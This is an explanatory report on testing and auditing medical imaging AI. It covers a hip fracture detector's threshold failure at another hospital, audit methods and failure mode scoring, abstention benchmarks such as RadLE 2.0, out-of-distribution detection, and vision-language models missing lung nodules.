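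The researchers tested the detector on 4,577 other hips from the same hospital's emergency department, 640 of them fractured. They determined whether each hip was fractured from X-ray reports, later scans and at least six months of surgical records. Surgeons had operated on 91.4% of the fractures, so this reference standard was much stronger than a second reading of the same X-ray. The researchers randomly selected 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips from this set for five radiologists to read.

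| | Detector | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.994 | 0.969 (all five combined) |
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 94.5% (best) |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 97.5% (best) |

The detector found two more fractures than the best radiologist and raised four fewer false alarms. The scoring rule helped the detector, because radiologists could call a fracture likely or unlikely while asking for another scan, and the researchers counted both answers as "no fracture". When they counted these uncertain answers as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a confidence interval that included the detector's AUC. Much of the detector's advantage therefore came from cases in which a radiologist would have asked for another scan. A definite answer from the first X-ray is still useful, because it can get a patient to surgery sooner.

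### A threshold that failed at Stanford

The researchers then ran the detector on 81 hip X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center, 40 of which showed a fracture. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from the Adelaide result. At the threshold of 0.62 chosen in Adelaide, the detector raised no false alarms but found only 30 of the 40 fractures. Its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75% (confidence interval about 59% to 87%), a drop that the small sample can't explain. The researchers say this drop would make the system "clinically unusable" there.

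They had to lower the threshold to 0.0001 to get sensitivity back above 95%. At that threshold, the detector had a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 87.8%. Some of the Stanford fractures had evidently scored close to zero, so a score of 0.0001 can't be read as a one in 10,000 chance of a fracture.

In the manuscript reprinted in Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), the researchers write that they had no reasonable explanation for the drop in sensitivity. They expected a model that kept its AUC to keep a fairly stable sensitivity too. But if every score at Stanford was lower, sensitivity would fall without any change in AUC, as it did for the invented tumour detector on darker images. It is still unclear why the scores were lower. The two hospitals' machines or image processing may have differed, but the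 researchers did not test this.

A new threshold would solve most of the problem, but a hospital needs confirmed fractures from its own patients to choose one. The researchers chose the 0.0001 threshold and measured its performance on the same 81 X-rays, so it would probably perform somewhat worse on new patients.

### Subgroups and abnormal bones

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had analysed the same hip fracture model by fracture type in 2019. Its sensitivity was 98.1% overall, 91.1% for cervical fractures and 90.0% for subtle ones. These percentages imply that the model missed about 12 of the 643 fractures, about seven of them cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. The 2022 study reports a lower overall sensitivity, 94.5%, for nearly the same number of fractures, probably because the 2019 analysis used a lower threshold.

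Detectors can do well on subtle fractures. AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures* describes a newer detector, OccuNet, that found 94.7% of the fractures that looked absent or unclear on the X-ray. Radiologists found 86.2% of them, and emergency doctors found 68.8%.

For the 2022 study, a radiologist again listed types of fracture before the test, and the researchers compared the detector's AUC with the radiologists' for each type. The radiologists did better only on subtle fractures, with an AUC of 0.982 against the detector's 0.964, and there were just nine such fractures. The researchers saw nothing obviously wrong in these results.

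The detector missed a badly displaced fracture, in which the broken ends had moved well apart, even though its AUC for both moderately and severely displaced fractures was 1.000. The missed fracture had presumably scored above almost every healthy hip but below the 0.62 threshold, so the miss barely lowered the AUC. Subgroup results should include sensitivity at the threshold in use as well as AUC.

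A radiologist then reviewed the detector's ten errors in the 400 hips, which were nine missed fractures and one false alarm. Abnormal bones seemed unusually common among these cases, so the researchers searched the whole set for similar ones. They found six patients with either a severely deformed femoral head (the ball of the hip joint) or Paget's disease, a disorder that disrupts bone renewal and changes the bone's texture on an X-ray. The detector was wrong about three of the six, or 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. Two of the three errors were missed fractures, and the other was the false alarm.

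Three errors in six patients are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. If the ten errors were spread at random among the 400 hips, three or more would fall in a given group of six about once in 4,600 tries. This figure overstates the evidence because the radiologist chose the group after seeing the errors, and any large set of X-rays contains many possible groups. The researchers treat the result as a lead to follow up.

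The displaced fracture suggests a different scenario, in which the broken pieces happen to line up in a normal-looking curve. The researchers made heat maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affected the score. The maps indicated that the detector relied mostly on the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone, part of a smooth curve called Shenton's line that radiologists also check. They rarely highlighted the outer edge, even where a fracture had clearly broken it. In the missed case, the displaced pieces formed a plausible curve, so the detector may have treated the hip as intact. Heat maps can mislead, and this is a single case, but the idea is easy to test on other displaced fractures whose pieces line up this way.

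### The audit stage by stage

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) uses the hip fracture study as the worked example for a general method. It adapts the method from a framework for technology companies and other organisations that audit their own AI. The participants should include the developers, who can change the model, and the doctors and hospital staff, who can change only how they use it. Specialists in the disease help both groups judge how an error would affect a patient.

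| Stage | What the auditors do | Example from the hip fracture audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | State what the model is for, what benefit it should bring and which outcomes must never happen | The detector should shorten the wait for admission and surgery |
| Mapping | Trace the steps before and after the model, list how each could fail and rank the failures | The auditor scored each failure for severity and frequency |
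| Collecting materials | Gather the model, test data, earlier results and a description of the training data | The auditor obtained the detector, test X-rays, heat maps and design documents |
| Testing | Review errors, measure subgroups and try worst-case inputs | The error review led to the six patients with abnormal bones |
| Reflection | Decide whether to keep, change, restrict or withdraw the model, and plan the next audit | The auditor proposed monitoring false alarms in deformed hips and possibly excluding such hips |

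Liu and colleagues give the training images a low priority. A network that makes almost no errors on these images can still fail on others. A written description of the patients in the training set is more useful because it can show which kinds of patients are missing. With such a description of Samsung's training data, an auditor in Sheffield could have predicted trouble with collapsed lobes before running the software. Auditors also rarely need a company's code, since submitting new cases and seeing the outputs gives them most of the same benefit.

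The testing stage combines error review, subgroup testing, and worst-case testing on rare cases, real or simulated. Error review and subgroup testing together revealed CheXNet's reliance on chest drains. In an example of worst-case testing, researchers showed that the letter marking left or right and the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead a COVID-19 detector. Liu and colleagues warn that subgroup results are only leads, because the groups are small and some will look bad by chance when many are tested. A larger sample has to confirm any problem.

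In the reflection stage, developers can retrain the model, move its threshold or rewrite its instructions. A hospital can add human checks, restrict the model to some patients or stop using it. It can also set a minimum performance in advance and switch the model off if results fall below it. Restricting use raises the same problem as the exclusions for Samsung's software, because somebody has to recognise the excluded patients first. A radiographer might notice a deformed hip, or the patient's record might mention Paget's disease. Liu and colleagues add that exclusion could leave these patients with worse care than everyone else.

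Nobody has settled who should carry out such audits, which require both medical and technical skills. Oakden-Rayner audited the hip fracture detector after co-writing the paper that introduced it. That made access easy, but an outsider might have questioned other things.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Auditors list the possible failures in the mapping stage with failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering. It has four steps:

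1. Divide the process into steps, from taking the X-ray to treating the patient.
2. For each step, list the ways it could go wrong and the likely causes.
3. Describe what each failure would do to the patient and who might notice in time.
4. Score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and combine the scores into a risk priority number.

The hip fracture audit used scores from 1 to 4 for severity and frequency. A severity of 4 meant that the failure could injure or kill someone, and 1 meant no injury. A frequency of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. The audit left out difficulty of detection because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures, so nearly all the failures would have had the same score.

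Analysts often multiply the three scores. The table shows the result for two failures of a cancer detector that a hospital runs on every chest X-ray. Each score ranges from 1 to 4.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | Effect on the patient | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour with lobar collapse | The detector reports nothing | The CT scan comes late and the cancer grows | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
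| Pneumothorax without a tumour | The detector correctly reports no tumour, and a doctor takes this as an all-clear | Treatment of the pneumothorax comes late | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |

The scores are invented, though the frequency score of 2 for the collapsed lobe has some basis. In Sheffield, Maiter and colleagues counted four such misses in eight months, or one every two months. Both failures score 2 for difficulty of detection, assuming a radiologist later reads every X-ray. If the hospital let the software clear X-rays without a radiologist, that score would rise to 4 and both products would double.

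A hospital can turn the collapse scenario into a unit test by running the detector on X-rays of collapsed lobes with confirmed tumours. The analysis also covers what happens after the detector's output, so the hospital can do a second check by looking up its most recent reports of lobar collapse in adults and counting how many of the patients had a CT scan. If few did, even a detector that labels every collapse correctly won't prevent the delay.

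Because the detector's answer is right in the pneumothorax scenario, the hospital has to test doctors using the detector, rather than the detector alone. The doctors could read the same set of X-rays, including some pneumothoraces, twice, several weeks apart. Half of them should see the message "no suspicious finding" on the screen in the first reading only, and the other half in the second only. The hospital decides in advance how many fewer pneumothoraces the doctors may report with the message than without it. If the drop is larger, the hospital can change the message to "checked for tumours only" and repeat the test.

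### Why multiplying ranks can mislead

The scores rank failures but don't measure how far apart they are. A failure that happens three times a day occurs about 550 times in six months, while a failure with a frequency score of 1 occurs at most once in that time. Multiplying the scores treats the first as only four times as frequent.

The order of the products can also depend on how the analyst numbers the levels. In the table, the pneumothorax ranks above the collapsed lobe, by 18 to 16. If the analyst numbered the four levels of severity 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the levels would stay in the same order, but the collapsed lobe would score 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 and the pneumothorax 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The hospital would then reverse its priorities.

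Multiplying the two scores can also give very different failures the same result. In the hip fracture audit, a failure that could kill someone but happens at most once in six months gets 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a harmless nuisance that happens several times a day.

Liu and colleagues say that the risk priority number is not a measure of safety and advise against setting a cut-off for acceptable risk. They recommend using it only to decide which risks to deal with first. But the objection applies to that use too, since the order itself can be arbitrary.

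A simple remedy is to deal with every failure that could kill someone before looking at the products. Another is to estimate real quantities. If the detector misses six tumours a year behind collapsed lobes, and radiologists overlook one in five of those, there will be 1.2 late cancer diagnoses a year. If 50 patients a year have a pneumothorax and no tumour mark, and the message leads doctors to overlook 2% of them, one patient a year will get late treatment. These inputs are guesses, but doctors can dispute each one and replace it with data, which is hard to do with a product of 18.

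### Finding scenarios that nobody listed

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that failure mode and effects analysis can be incomplete and that different teams may get different results. The hip fracture study is an example of an incomplete analysis. Its subgroups described the fracture's location and displacement but not the condition of the surrounding bone, so measuring the model's performance on every subgroup would not have revealed the problem with Paget's disease. Reviewing the model's errors did reveal it, but that method requires someone to know which answers were wrong, and it cannot reveal problems with a condition that is absent from the test set.

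Once a detector is in use, hospitals can learn from incident reports. They usually don't have a confirmed diagnosis for every patient, so Liu and colleagues suggest using records of adverse events and feedback from doctors, while being clear about the limits of these sources. Liu and colleagues also want hospitals to report errors caught in time, because another hospital may not have the same safeguard.

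Incident reports over-represent errors that are easy to notice. A doctor sees a false alarm on a pacemaker the same day, but may not find a missed tumour until months later, when nobody connects it with the software. A hospital can partly correct for this by checking the earlier X-rays of patients newly diagnosed with cancer. The Sheffield researchers used the cancer team's records to find the missed cancers in much the same way.

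Radiologists can also list conditions that look like the disease or hide it, as the ACR's radiologists did for pneumothorax. A radiologist asked which conditions change the shape or texture of a hip might well have named Paget's disease. But such lists reflect what confuses people. Liu and colleagues note that 60% to 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, such as not searching the whole image or stopping after finding one abnormality. A network processes the whole image every time and makes different mistakes. Few radiologists would list an obvious displaced fracture as a difficult case.

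A list of medical conditions also leaves out clues unrelated to the bone. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) showed that a network can use information about the patient and the care they received. The auditors should therefore ask radiographers and emergency staff how they handle patients with a suspected fracture differently from others, since the detector could use any difference visible on the X-ray as a shortcut.

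### An automated auditor

*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, a program that uses the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to automate some of this work. The user tells it what the imaging model is for and where the hospital will use it. Two copies of the language model then debate which performance measures to use and which of 22 kinds of image alteration to apply. The program runs the tests on a sample of the user's images and writes a report with suggested remedies. An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs about 50 US cents.

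Kuhn and Buettner first tried ModelAuditor on a prize-winning melanoma detector, specifying that rural clinics would take the photographs with smartphones. In ModelAuditor's tests, modest changes in brightness cut the detector's sensitivity from 59% to 47%. The tests also showed that the detector worked best when the mole was centred and slightly enlarged, and that its scores were overconfident. On a separate collection of less carefully framed photographs, the detector's AUC was more than 15% lower.

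The researchers believe this confirms the program's predictions. It does show that the detector was fragile, but the new photographs differed in lighting, framing and background all at once, so we can't tell which difference caused the drop. The program's plain-language summary was also wrong. According to the summary, the detector would miss one in three melanomas in typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 47% means missing more than half.

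In a second experiment, the researchers retrained networks with the image alterations that ModelAuditor recommended. Networks trained on Stanford chest X-rays then improved more on the NIH collection than networks retrained with a standard set of alterations. Results were similar for skin images and microscope slides of lymph nodes. Across the experiments, the recommended alterations recovered 15% to 25% of the performance lost on outside data. If a network's AUC had fallen by 0.07, that would restore only 0.01 to 0.02.

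Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that no catalogue of simulated changes can be complete and that a weaker language model might choose badly. A more serious limit is that ModelAuditor's alterations, like those in the bone age stress tests, don't add disease. The tool could have shown the Adelaide team that the detector might be sensitive to another hospital's images, but it could not have altered an image of a normal hip to show Paget's disease.

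Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and users can replace it with a newer language model by changing one line of code. A newer model could probably suggest Paget's disease or a collapsed lobe if asked for difficult cases. The hospital would then have to find X-rays of patients with such conditions and confirm their diagnoses, which takes far longer than the ten-minute audit.

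## Whether a model can tell that it should not read a case

No test set covers every kind of patient, so hospitals would also like a model to abstain from cases it would probably get wrong and pass them to a human. In July 2026, a research group in India released RadLE 2.0, a diagnostic test that lets AI models answer "I don't know". The best of 16 models scored 758 points out of 2,000, while radiologists scored 988.7. On accuracy alone, though, the leading model came close to the radiologists.

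### The RadLE tests

In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced the first version of the RadLE test, which had 50 difficult cases, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51%, and averaged 57% over three runs when set to reason for longer.

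The first version of RadLE counted only correct diagnoses. RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and requires a confidence rating from 0 to 4 with each answer. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

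Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate but scored lower, so it must have been too confident in wrong answers or not confident enough in right ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a separate index of how well a model hands uncertain cases to a human. Many of the medical and freely downloadable models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence.

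The developers plan to keep adding models, so these results cover the models available in mid-2026. They also chose difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often a model would misread an ordinary chest X-ray.

A model that is confident in a wrong diagnosis can mislead doctors. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a case in which four of five readers accepted a language model's incorrect diagnosis.

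### When abstaining beats answering

Suppose that a model has a probability p of being right and stakes s points on its answer. Its expected score is:

p × s − (1 − p) × s = s × (2p − 1)

The expected score is above zero only if p, the probability that the answer is right, is more than 0.5, so the model should abstain whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. The maximum is 10 points per case. At full confidence, an answer with a 70% chance of being right gains 4 points on average, and one with a 40% chance loses 2.

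A model that answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 80 right and 120 wrong would score −400, which is worse than if it had refused them all. A test that counts only correct answers doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so it would give the same model 40% and never reward it for abstaining.

Two models can get the same total score even if one makes far more confident errors. A model that gets 138 cases right and 62 wrong at full confidence scores 760, the same as a model that gets 100 right and 24 wrong and abstains on 76.

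The scoring rule may also discourage honest confidence ratings. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one at every confidence level, the expected score is s × (2p − 1), where s is the size of the reward and p is the probability of being right. Whenever p is above 0.5, this score is highest at the top confidence level, so a model that is 55% sure would score best on average by reporting full confidence.

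A hospital would rarely want to abstain only below 50%, because a missed cancer does more harm than a correct reading does good. Let g be the benefit of a right answer, L the harm of a wrong one, and a the cost of sending the case to a radiologist. Answering is better when p × g − (1 − p) × L is greater than −a, which gives:

p > (L − a) / (g + L)

Suppose a correct answer has a benefit of g = 1, a wrong answer does harm of L = 9, and abstaining does harm of a = 1. The model should then answer only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. In a clinic where radiologists are scarce and a is 4, the threshold falls to 50%. The same model should therefore abstain more often in some hospitals than in others.

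### Scores that can trigger abstention

An ordinary imaging network can't produce a written statement of confidence as a chatbot can, so developers have to compute a score from the network's internal numbers and choose a cut-off at which it abstains.

The simplest choice is the highest class probability. The network produces a number z<sub>i</sub> for each possible diagnosis i, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

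p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> / (sum of e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup> over all diagnoses j)

If the numbers for "normal", "pneumonia" and "tumour" are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With a cut-off of 0.80, the model would abstain, because its highest probability is 0.67. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with showing that the highest probability can help detect both wrong answers and unfamiliar images.

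Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread:

H = −(sum of p<sub>i</sub> × log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>)

Entropy is zero when one diagnosis has all the probability. In the example it is 1.2, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three diagnoses. For a single yes-or-no finding, entropy and highest class probability put cases in the same order, because both depend only on how far the probability is from 0.5.

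The Mahalanobis distance ignores the final probabilities and measures how far an image lies from the training data. It uses the list of numbers that the network computes just before its answer, written f(x) for an image x. Developers compute the average list μ<sub>c</sub> for each diagnosis c in the training data, and a table S, the covariance matrix, of how much the numbers vary and which ones vary together. The distance to the nearest diagnosis is:

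D(x) = the smallest value, over all c, of √[(f(x) − μ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>T</sup> S<sup>−1</sup> (f(x) − μ<sub>c</sub>)]

Dividing by S makes a difference count for more if the training images rarely vary in that way. Suppose f(x) consists of two unrelated numbers. In training, the first averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. An image with the values 14 and 50 then has a distance of 4, and one with the values 10 and 70 has a distance of 1.

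*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors of unfamiliar images on tissue slides, surgical video frames and brain scans. The table shows averages for the harder cases, which resemble the training images but contain something new, such as another type of cell. The last column assumes a cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Detector | AUC | Unfamiliar images it accepts |
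|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.532 | 92% |
| Generalised entropy | 0.535 | 92% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 0.786 | 51% |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.961 | 12% |

The two scores based on probability did little better than chance, because a network can assign higher probabilities to its answers on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. When one network identified a surgical instrument as a grasper, the average probability it assigned to that answer was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs, which were not in its training data.

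### Fewer cases read and fewer errors

Coverage is the share of cases that a model reads on its own. Lowering it usually reduces the error rate among those cases but gives radiologists more work.

The invented tumour detector, with its threshold at 60, made 105 errors in 1,000 patients, of which 95 were false alarms and 10 were missed tumours. If it abstained on scores from 40 to 79, it would pass 191 patients to a radiologist and make 24 errors among the other 809, reducing its error rate from 10.5% to 3.0%. But it would still miss, with apparent confidence, the five tumours that score below 40. If those are the five tumours hidden behind collapsed lung, abstention would not help any of these patients.

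*Bayesian deep learning with selective inference for uncertainty-aware breast ultrasound classification* reports accuracy of 93.16% on all 117 test cases and 97.26% on the 73 that the model did not reject. These percentages correspond to eight and two errors, so rejecting the other 44 cases avoided six errors but also excluded 38 cases that the model would have classified correctly.

*AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study that applied an entropy cut-off to four chest X-ray findings. At 70% coverage on the NIH collection, meaning the model answered 70% of cases and declined the rest, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose by 0.07 to 0.09, and the corresponding error fell by 25% to 36%. The improvement also held when the researchers trained the model on one collection and tested it on another.

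These figures suggest that the balanced error fell from roughly 27% to 19%, which is still high. The workload may also be larger than it looks, because the model abstains separately on each finding. The share of X-rays with at least one finding for a radiologist to check would be 30% if the model always abstained on the same X-rays, and 76% if its abstentions on the four findings were independent.

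Letting a model abstain when it is unsure can make its results worse. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* reports that models were often unsure of correct answers and confident in wrong ones, particularly for conditions with few training examples. Such a model withholds correct answers while still giving wrong ones, and overall performance figures can hide this.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) measured how well a classifier's margin, the distance of its score from the threshold, reveals its errors. Across three collections, the AUC was 0.61 to 0.69 for findings that one network had flagged and 0.70 to 0.84 for those it had not. Adding information from heat maps changed these AUCs by −0.023 to +0.002.

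The better AUC for unflagged findings shows how well the classifier ranks patients with the disease above those without it, which is its ordinary task. This is because a smaller margin below the threshold means a higher score for disease. A missed tumour with a score near zero has a large margin, so it looks like a safe answer.

### Wrong images and unfamiliar diseases

Some images are plainly unsuitable, such as an elbow X-ray sent to a bone age model or a badly exposed chest X-ray. Software can check for these before the diagnostic model runs. A simple program can count the pixels that are completely black or white, and a small network can identify the body part and whether the image is upside down. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of such tools, some using AI and others traditional image processing,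 developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries.

When quality control rejects an X-ray, the hospital should send it to a radiologist as well as consider a repeat, because disease can resemble a technical fault. When a whole lung collapses, for example, one side of the chest can look almost uniformly white. Quality control is also unlikely to reject a sharp, well-exposed X-ray just because it shows an unfamiliar disease.

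Researchers call an unseen disease in the usual kind of image a "near" case and a different kind of image a "far" case, as in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), but definitions vary. *DIsoN* (2025) used tissue slides, with another type of cancer as the near case and another stain as the far case. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) compared CT scans of lung cancer with other chest scans and with scans of the kidneys and pancreas. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) used small benchmark images of several kinds.

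| Work | Familiar images | AUC, far cases | AUC, near cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DIsoN* | Tissue slides | 0.983 | 0.690 |
| Gutbrod and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance, last features only | Tissue slides | 0.909 | 0.632 |
| *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* | CT scans of lung cancer | Nearly 1 | 0.933 and 0.958 |
| *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* | Small benchmark images | 1.000 | 0.902 |

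Far cases are therefore often easy to catch, but not with every detector. On the surgical images, the Mahalanobis distance computed from the last features had an AUC of 0.51 for far cases, about the same as chance.

The higher figures for near cases probably overstate how well a detector would catch a new disease in a hospital's own X-rays. The near cases in *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* included both chest X-rays and images of abdominal organs, so at least some were a different kind of image from the familiar images. The CT detector learned from examples of unfamiliar scans, but developers can't supply examples of a condition they haven't anticipated.

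Many detectors also respond to the scanner rather than the disease. In the comparison by Gutbrod and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance across all layers separated tissue slides with a new cell type from familiar slides almost perfectly when the new slides also came from a different scanner and institution. It did much worse when they came from the same scanner and institution as the training images. The early layers of a network respond to edges and colours, which a change of scanner alters throughout the image.

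The same problem could affect *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026), because its familiar and unfamiliar slides came from different collections. Differences in preparation may have helped its detector tell them apart. Even with that possible advantage, the detector did worst on rare lung cancers, with an AUC of 0.870, compared with 0.976 for lung tissue with non-cancerous conditions, including atelectasis.

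### Why a collapsed lobe may look familiar

A nodule detector can give a confident "no" on an X-ray of a collapsed lobe because the X-ray shows no nodule. If the detector gives a 2% probability of a nodule, the highest class probability is 98% and the entropy is only 0.14 bits, out of a maximum of 1. Both scores make the "no" look safe, even if a tumour caused the collapse.

The Mahalanobis distance flags the case only if the collapse changes the network's internal values in an unusual way. The collapse may not do this in a network that has learned only to find nodules, especially if the collapsed lobe lies behind the heart. Gutbrod and colleagues found a similar effect in surgical video, where moderate smoke was hard to detect, probably because it often lay away from the instruments the network had learned to identify.

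*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that methods for detecting unfamiliar images have a basic limit. A network's features may not separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and even when a few features do, developers can't know which ones without examples of the unfamiliar images. The methods test for unusual features or unconfident answers, and neither is the same as being outside the training data.

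A detector that works fairly well would still produce many unnecessary refusals. In Sheffield, Samsung's software missed about one cancer with a collapsed lung in every 1,430 X-rays. Suppose a detector refuses half of such cases and 5% of ordinary X-rays, which are roughly the rates for the Mahalanobis distance in the table of detectors. Among 14,300 X-rays, it would refuse five of the ten missed cancers and about 715 other X-rays. A radiologist who had to read 143 unnecessary refusals for each useful one might stop treating a refusal as a warning.

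A hospital can add abstention to its unit test for collapsed lung. If the product refuses to read an X-ray of a collapsed lobe with a tumour, the hospital can count that as a pass, provided the refusal leads a radiologist to read the X-ray promptly. The hospital must also limit refusals on ordinary X-rays, just as it limits false alarms.

### Unfamiliar images that a model reads correctly

An image can be unfamiliar to a model and still be easy to read. Chest-CAD performed almost as well on outside X-rays as on its own, and the developer's model tested at Trillium did better on poor-quality X-rays than on critical findings. A detector that rejected every X-ray from a new scanner or of slightly poor quality would discard many correct answers.

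*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a model can be right about images unlike its training data and wrong about images very like it. For the model trained on MURA, for example, worn joints resembled the training images but were often mislabelled.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* compared a classifier's AUC on images that detectors flagged as unusual with its AUC on the whole test set. The average difference was 0.077 and 0.053 for two established detectors and 0.103 for the paper's own method. An unusual image is therefore only a weak sign of poor performance, so a hospital needs separate checks for whether an image is unfamiliar and whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong.

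### Detecting failures without labels

A hospital can also look for signs of failure across many patients. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this without confirmed diagnoses. The method relies on the finding that slightly different versions of a model disagree more on data that the model handles badly.

1. Developers train a network whose last layer has a range of plausible parameters instead of one fixed set. Drawing from that range gives K versions of the model.
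2. They take a batch of m familiar cases and compute, for each version, the share of cases on which its answer differs from that of the average model. They record the highest share among the K versions.
3. They repeat this with many batches to learn how high the figure goes when nothing is wrong.
4. The hospital computes the same figure for m new patients. The program raises an alert if the figure is at or above, for example, the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

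With that cut-off, about 5% of batches would trigger an alert even if nothing had changed. Nguyen and colleagues designed the method to ignore changes in patients or equipment that don't harm the model's performance. They tested it on tissue slides, patient records and everyday photographs, so its value for X-rays is still unproven.

The method could warn a hospital that a new X-ray machine has made a model unreliable. It won't find one patient with an unfamiliar disease, because in a batch of 1,000 X-rays, one X-ray of a collapsed lobe can change the disagreement rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. The hospital would also need a developer to build the method into the product, because it requires access to the model's neural network.

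### Whether broad training removes the problem

Vision-language models learn from many kinds of images and text, so fewer conditions should be new to them. They can also mention findings outside a fixed list. But broad training doesn't ensure that a model notices a finding. Earlier tests showed that some of these models rely on chest drains.

Researchers at Kobe University tested six such models on 247 chest X-rays, 154 of which showed a single nodule. The nodules averaged 17.3 mm. The researchers published the results on 5 August 2026, and AuntMinnie reported them in *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

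| Model | Nodule reported, of 154 X-rays with one | Nodule reported, of 93 X-rays without one |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 42 (27.3%) | 27 (29.0%) |
| RadVLM | 17 (11.0%) | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 12 (7.8%) | 11 (11.8%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 (6.5%) | 6 (6.5%) |
| MedGemma-4b-it | 8 (5.2%) | 0 |
| CheXpert Plus | 1 (0.6%) | 4 (4.3%) |

LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity, but it reported nodules slightly more often on X-rays without them than on X-rays with them. Only RadVLM and MedGemma reported nodules more often when they were present. Nodules are a common finding, so a lack of examples in medicine can't easily explain the misses.

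Five models in the test received only a general request for a concise report, and CheXpert Plus received no prompt, so a model might have found more nodules if the researchers had asked about them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and several are small. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, two years before RadLE 2.0. The results don't show how Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3 Pro would perform on the test.

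Other tests suggest that performance depends heavily on the model and the finding. In January 2026, *A comparative accuracy study of multimodal LLMs, VLM and agent-based framework* also found that general-purpose models had high specificity but low sensitivity for nodules. Two medical models, MedRAX and BiomedCLIP, tended to do better, but two others, CXR-LLaVA and XrayGPT, did worst. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* tested five models on X-rays from an emergency department. Their sensitivity was 69% to 87% for an enlarged heart but 2% to 20% for emphysema.

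The most favourable recent evidence is a company press release from November 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*. It describes models that use earlier scans and clinical information as well as the current image. In 100,000 chest X-rays, expert radiologists confirmed findings that the original reports had missed, which increased detection by 57.5% for nodules or masses and 46.5% for pneumothorax.

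These models are much more capable than the Kobe results suggest. But the experts reviewed only cases in which the model or the original report had flagged a finding, so if both missed a tumour behind a collapsed lobe, the study would not have counted it.

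## What regulators and hospitals require before a device is used

Models can give wrong answers with high confidence, so regulators and hospitals have to look for failures before doctors use a device. As of December 2026, US, EU and UK regulators expect makers to test their devices on suitable patients and disclose known limitations. None of their rules requires a test on a specific edge case, such as a tumour behind a collapsed lobe.

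### From the developer to FDA clearance

A chest X-ray cancer detector usually reaches US hospitals through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA has separate binding rules for software that marks possible abnormalities, software that rates how suspicious a lesion looks, and software that alerts doctors to urgent cases.

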